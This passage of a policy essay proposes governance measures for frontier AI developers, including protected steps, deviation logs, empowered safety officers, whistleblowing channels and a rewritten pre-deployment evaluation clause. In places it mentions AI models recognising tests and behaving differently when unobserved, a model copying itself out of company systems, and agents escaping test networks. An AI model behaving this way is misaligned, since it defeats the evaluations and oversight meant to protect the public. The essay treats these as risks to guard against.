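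The other danger of requiring a fixed result is that the result in a test can differ from the result in real use. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Requiring a fixed result therefore works well for regulating how often attackers get past a filter, but poorly for regulating whether a model would behave well unobserved.

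### Name the steps that nobody may change

A framework could protect a few core steps from change, just as hospitals could adapt the surgical checklist more safely if they kept the spoken checks. Staff under pressure then wouldn't have to argue each time about whether a step matters. Anthropic similarly promises to maintain filters at least as robust as its original ones, whatever its competitors do, although "specifics may change".

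Naming a priority can help a large company act. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to install filters, keep them running as other systems changed, handle complaints from customers whose requests the filters wrongly blocked, and get partner companies to use them too. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he doubts it would have happened without a policy.

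When he wrote this in February 2026, the filters had been off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for about nine months, and the company did not yet know. A core step needs a separate check that someone is still doing it.

A short list of core steps draws effort away from everything else, so it matters a great deal whether a company chooses the right ones. In security, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a model's large files. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it more generally. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders.

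### Log every deviation

American aviation law lets a pilot break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, and the regulator can then ask for a written report. The pilot has to be able to defend the decision afterwards. If many pilots report breaking the same rule, the regulator learns that the rule may need to change.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this. When it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, and explain how they affected overall risk. This is much better than a promise never to deviate, which would encourage staff to hide mistakes.

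However, explanations can become a formality. Companies listed in London have to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot and colleagues found in 2010 that companies often gave standard explanations with little information for investors. Anthropic decides for itself which deviations are "noteworthy" enough to report.

A log can't include deviations that nobody has noticed, as with the contractor filters. Software could catch some of them by sending each service a harmless request that the filter should block, and raising an alert if the service answers.

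### Give safety staff money, time and the power to stop

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the work has "sufficient" resources. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on risk reports. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and since the chief executive runs the company, the officer would probably need the board's support to prevail.

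The best evidence on this kind of authority comes from banks. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) measured the strength of risk management at large American banks by signs such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis performed better and had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may have been more willing to pay risk officers well, so the officers' authority may not explain the whole difference.

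Formal power is little use to people who don't have time to gather evidence. A company could fix the number of testers and their computing budget before it sets a launch date, and Williams and Freund have suggested minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals. Staff can still fail to use their power. An officer who has approved twenty launches in a row may find it hard to refuse the next one, so it helps if a launch can't go ahead without the officer's signature.

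### Let people report problems safely

An employee may know about a skipped test months before an auditor could find out. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate and to protect people from retaliation, and the board gets quarterly updates on all reports, even those that prove unfounded. Departing employees don't have to sign anything that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

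AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that an earlier version of this procedure covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. If the company follows a rule that an employee thinks is inadequate, the employee has no breach to report. Anthropic has since given staff an informal way to ask questions, but that too is for possible violations.

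Anthropic ran its channel through NAVEX, a company that supplies hotlines to many employers. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found in NAVEX's records that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Frequent reports may therefore mean that staff trust the hotline, and a board should worry if there are none. However, the reports in the study concerned ordinary matters like fraud and harassment, which most employees can recognise more easily than a badly designed test.

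California's SB 53 adds legal protection, but its main whistleblower section covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer outside that group who reports a legal violation probably has protection under California's general whistleblower law, but may not if they report a serious danger that breaks no law.

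The narrow definition also leaves out contractors, who can be the first to see a problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 about a second incident on its contractor platforms, this one involving its vendors' workers.

### Measure the safety culture

Staff are more likely to report a problem if they expect their managers to welcome the report. Companies in dangerous industries often survey staff about this expectation, and the results can lead to useful changes. In a 2002 experiment at an equipment repair centre, Dov Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups but not in the comparison groups.

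An average score can hide disagreement between groups. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes compared how people in a Norwegian oil and gas organisation imagined safety rules with how they carried them out, looking separately at three sub-cultures, including managers and engineers. An AI developer would learn more by comparing its testers' answers with its executives' than from a company-wide average. It could ask both groups, for example, whether they expect a launch delay to hurt their careers.

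Companies can also measure the wrong kind of safety. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people. The crew had a good record on slips and falls, but that was little evidence of whether anyone would act on a worrying pressure test. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a low rate of rude or biased answers as evidence about catastrophic risks.

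Survey scores become less reliable once they affect anyone's bonus, because managers can then coach their staff on how to answer. A company would do better to use the scores to decide where to look for problems.

### Plan a shared response for when prevention fails

Most frameworks focus on preventing disasters and contain much less about how several organisations should respond together once one has begun. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that incentives make this gap predictable. A company that keeps emergency staff on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

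Some other fields agree on deadlines and definitions before an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a possible international health emergency and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to debate what "serious" means during one. Mengesha proposes a registry that would serve a similar purpose for AI. A public body would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and some participants might have to post money that they would lose if they failed to act.

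The proposal has some experimental support. Mengesha cites laboratory games in which players had to pool enough money to prevent a climate disaster. When players didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI developers don't know where their danger point is either. The registry might make them more willing to act by showing each what the others had promised, but nobody has tried it.

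A framework's likely weakness is that filing a plan is much easier than being able to carry it out. BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals to protect, and gave an expert who had died in 2005 as a contact. Outside scoring may not catch such problems. In 2019, an international index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Unannounced drills would be a better test. A regulator could phone a developer on a Sunday and time how long it takes to shut down every copy of a model.

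### Rewriting one clause

These remedies depend on terms clear enough for people to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a proposed federal framework for AI based its evaluation and whistleblowing duties on the term "severe risk" without defining it. The institute compared this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

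The word "before" in "evaluate the model before deployment" may be misleading, because an evaluation can itself be a dangerous use of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which it was, because the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards and could reach real computer systems. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models this way.

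Here is how a developer might rewrite the duty for hacking ability. The numbers are examples, although 20 working days matches the period suggested for independent evaluators in the EU's Code.

| Question | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The head of evaluations runs the tests and signs the result. This person reports to the board's safety committee and has no responsibility for launches. |
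| When? | Before anyone except the testers can use the model, including other employees, contractors and launch partners. Testers repeat the work every six months, and whenever new tools clearly increase what the model can do. |
| In which settings? | Testers measure the model's full ability without safeguards, on a sealed and continuously monitored network that a separate team has tried to escape from. Outside partners must meet the same conditions. Testers then check the safeguards on every service where the model will run. Each month, security staff compare the list of services with records of where the company's models are actually answering requests. |
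| With what resources? | At least eight full-time testers, a reserved computing budget and 20 working days with the finished model. If testing starts late, the launch moves. |
| What counts as failure? | The model completes any task on a list that the testers fixed in advance; or they cannot rule out that it could; or a required safeguard is not running; or the tests are incomplete. |
| What happens then? | Nobody else gets access until stronger safeguards are running and testers have failed to get past them. Only the board's committee can make an exception, by a recorded vote after hearing from the head of evaluations. The company publishes the decision and its reasons within 14 days. |
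| What can change? | Testers may change their methods if they log the change and the reason within two working days. Any amendment that weakens this clause applies only to models whose testing starts at least 90 days later. |

The clause would have prevented some of the disputes and failures of the past two years. It names launch partners, so nobody would need to argue about whether Claude Mythos Preview's launch partners counted as the public. The monthly comparison could have revealed the contractor platforms missing from Anthropic's risk report. A sealed, monitored network would have made OpenAI's July attack much harder, though agents might still find a way out that the separate team had missed.

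Testers keep a lot of discretion. They choose the tasks, decide how to prompt the model, and judge whether they have tried hard enough to rule an ability out. A stricter clause could specify 50 prompts, but testers might then stop at 50, and the prompts would soon be out of date. Retesting after every tiny change would be wasteful, so the head of evaluations also decides whether an updated model is different enough to need the full 20 days. The product team doesn't make this decision because it has the most to gain from calling an update minor.

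The board can make exceptions because a complete ban could sometimes increase the danger. For example, people who defend important software may need early access to a model that is good at finding flaws in that software. An exception requires a vote and a published reason, so the directors would have to defend it under their own names.

This version would add about a month to a release, and a competitor may launch something better in that time, so executives would have a strong reason to weaken it. They could do that because it is still the company's own document. But the 90-day delay would also apply to repealing the clause, so a company could not escape the clause for a model it was already waiting to launch without openly breaking it.
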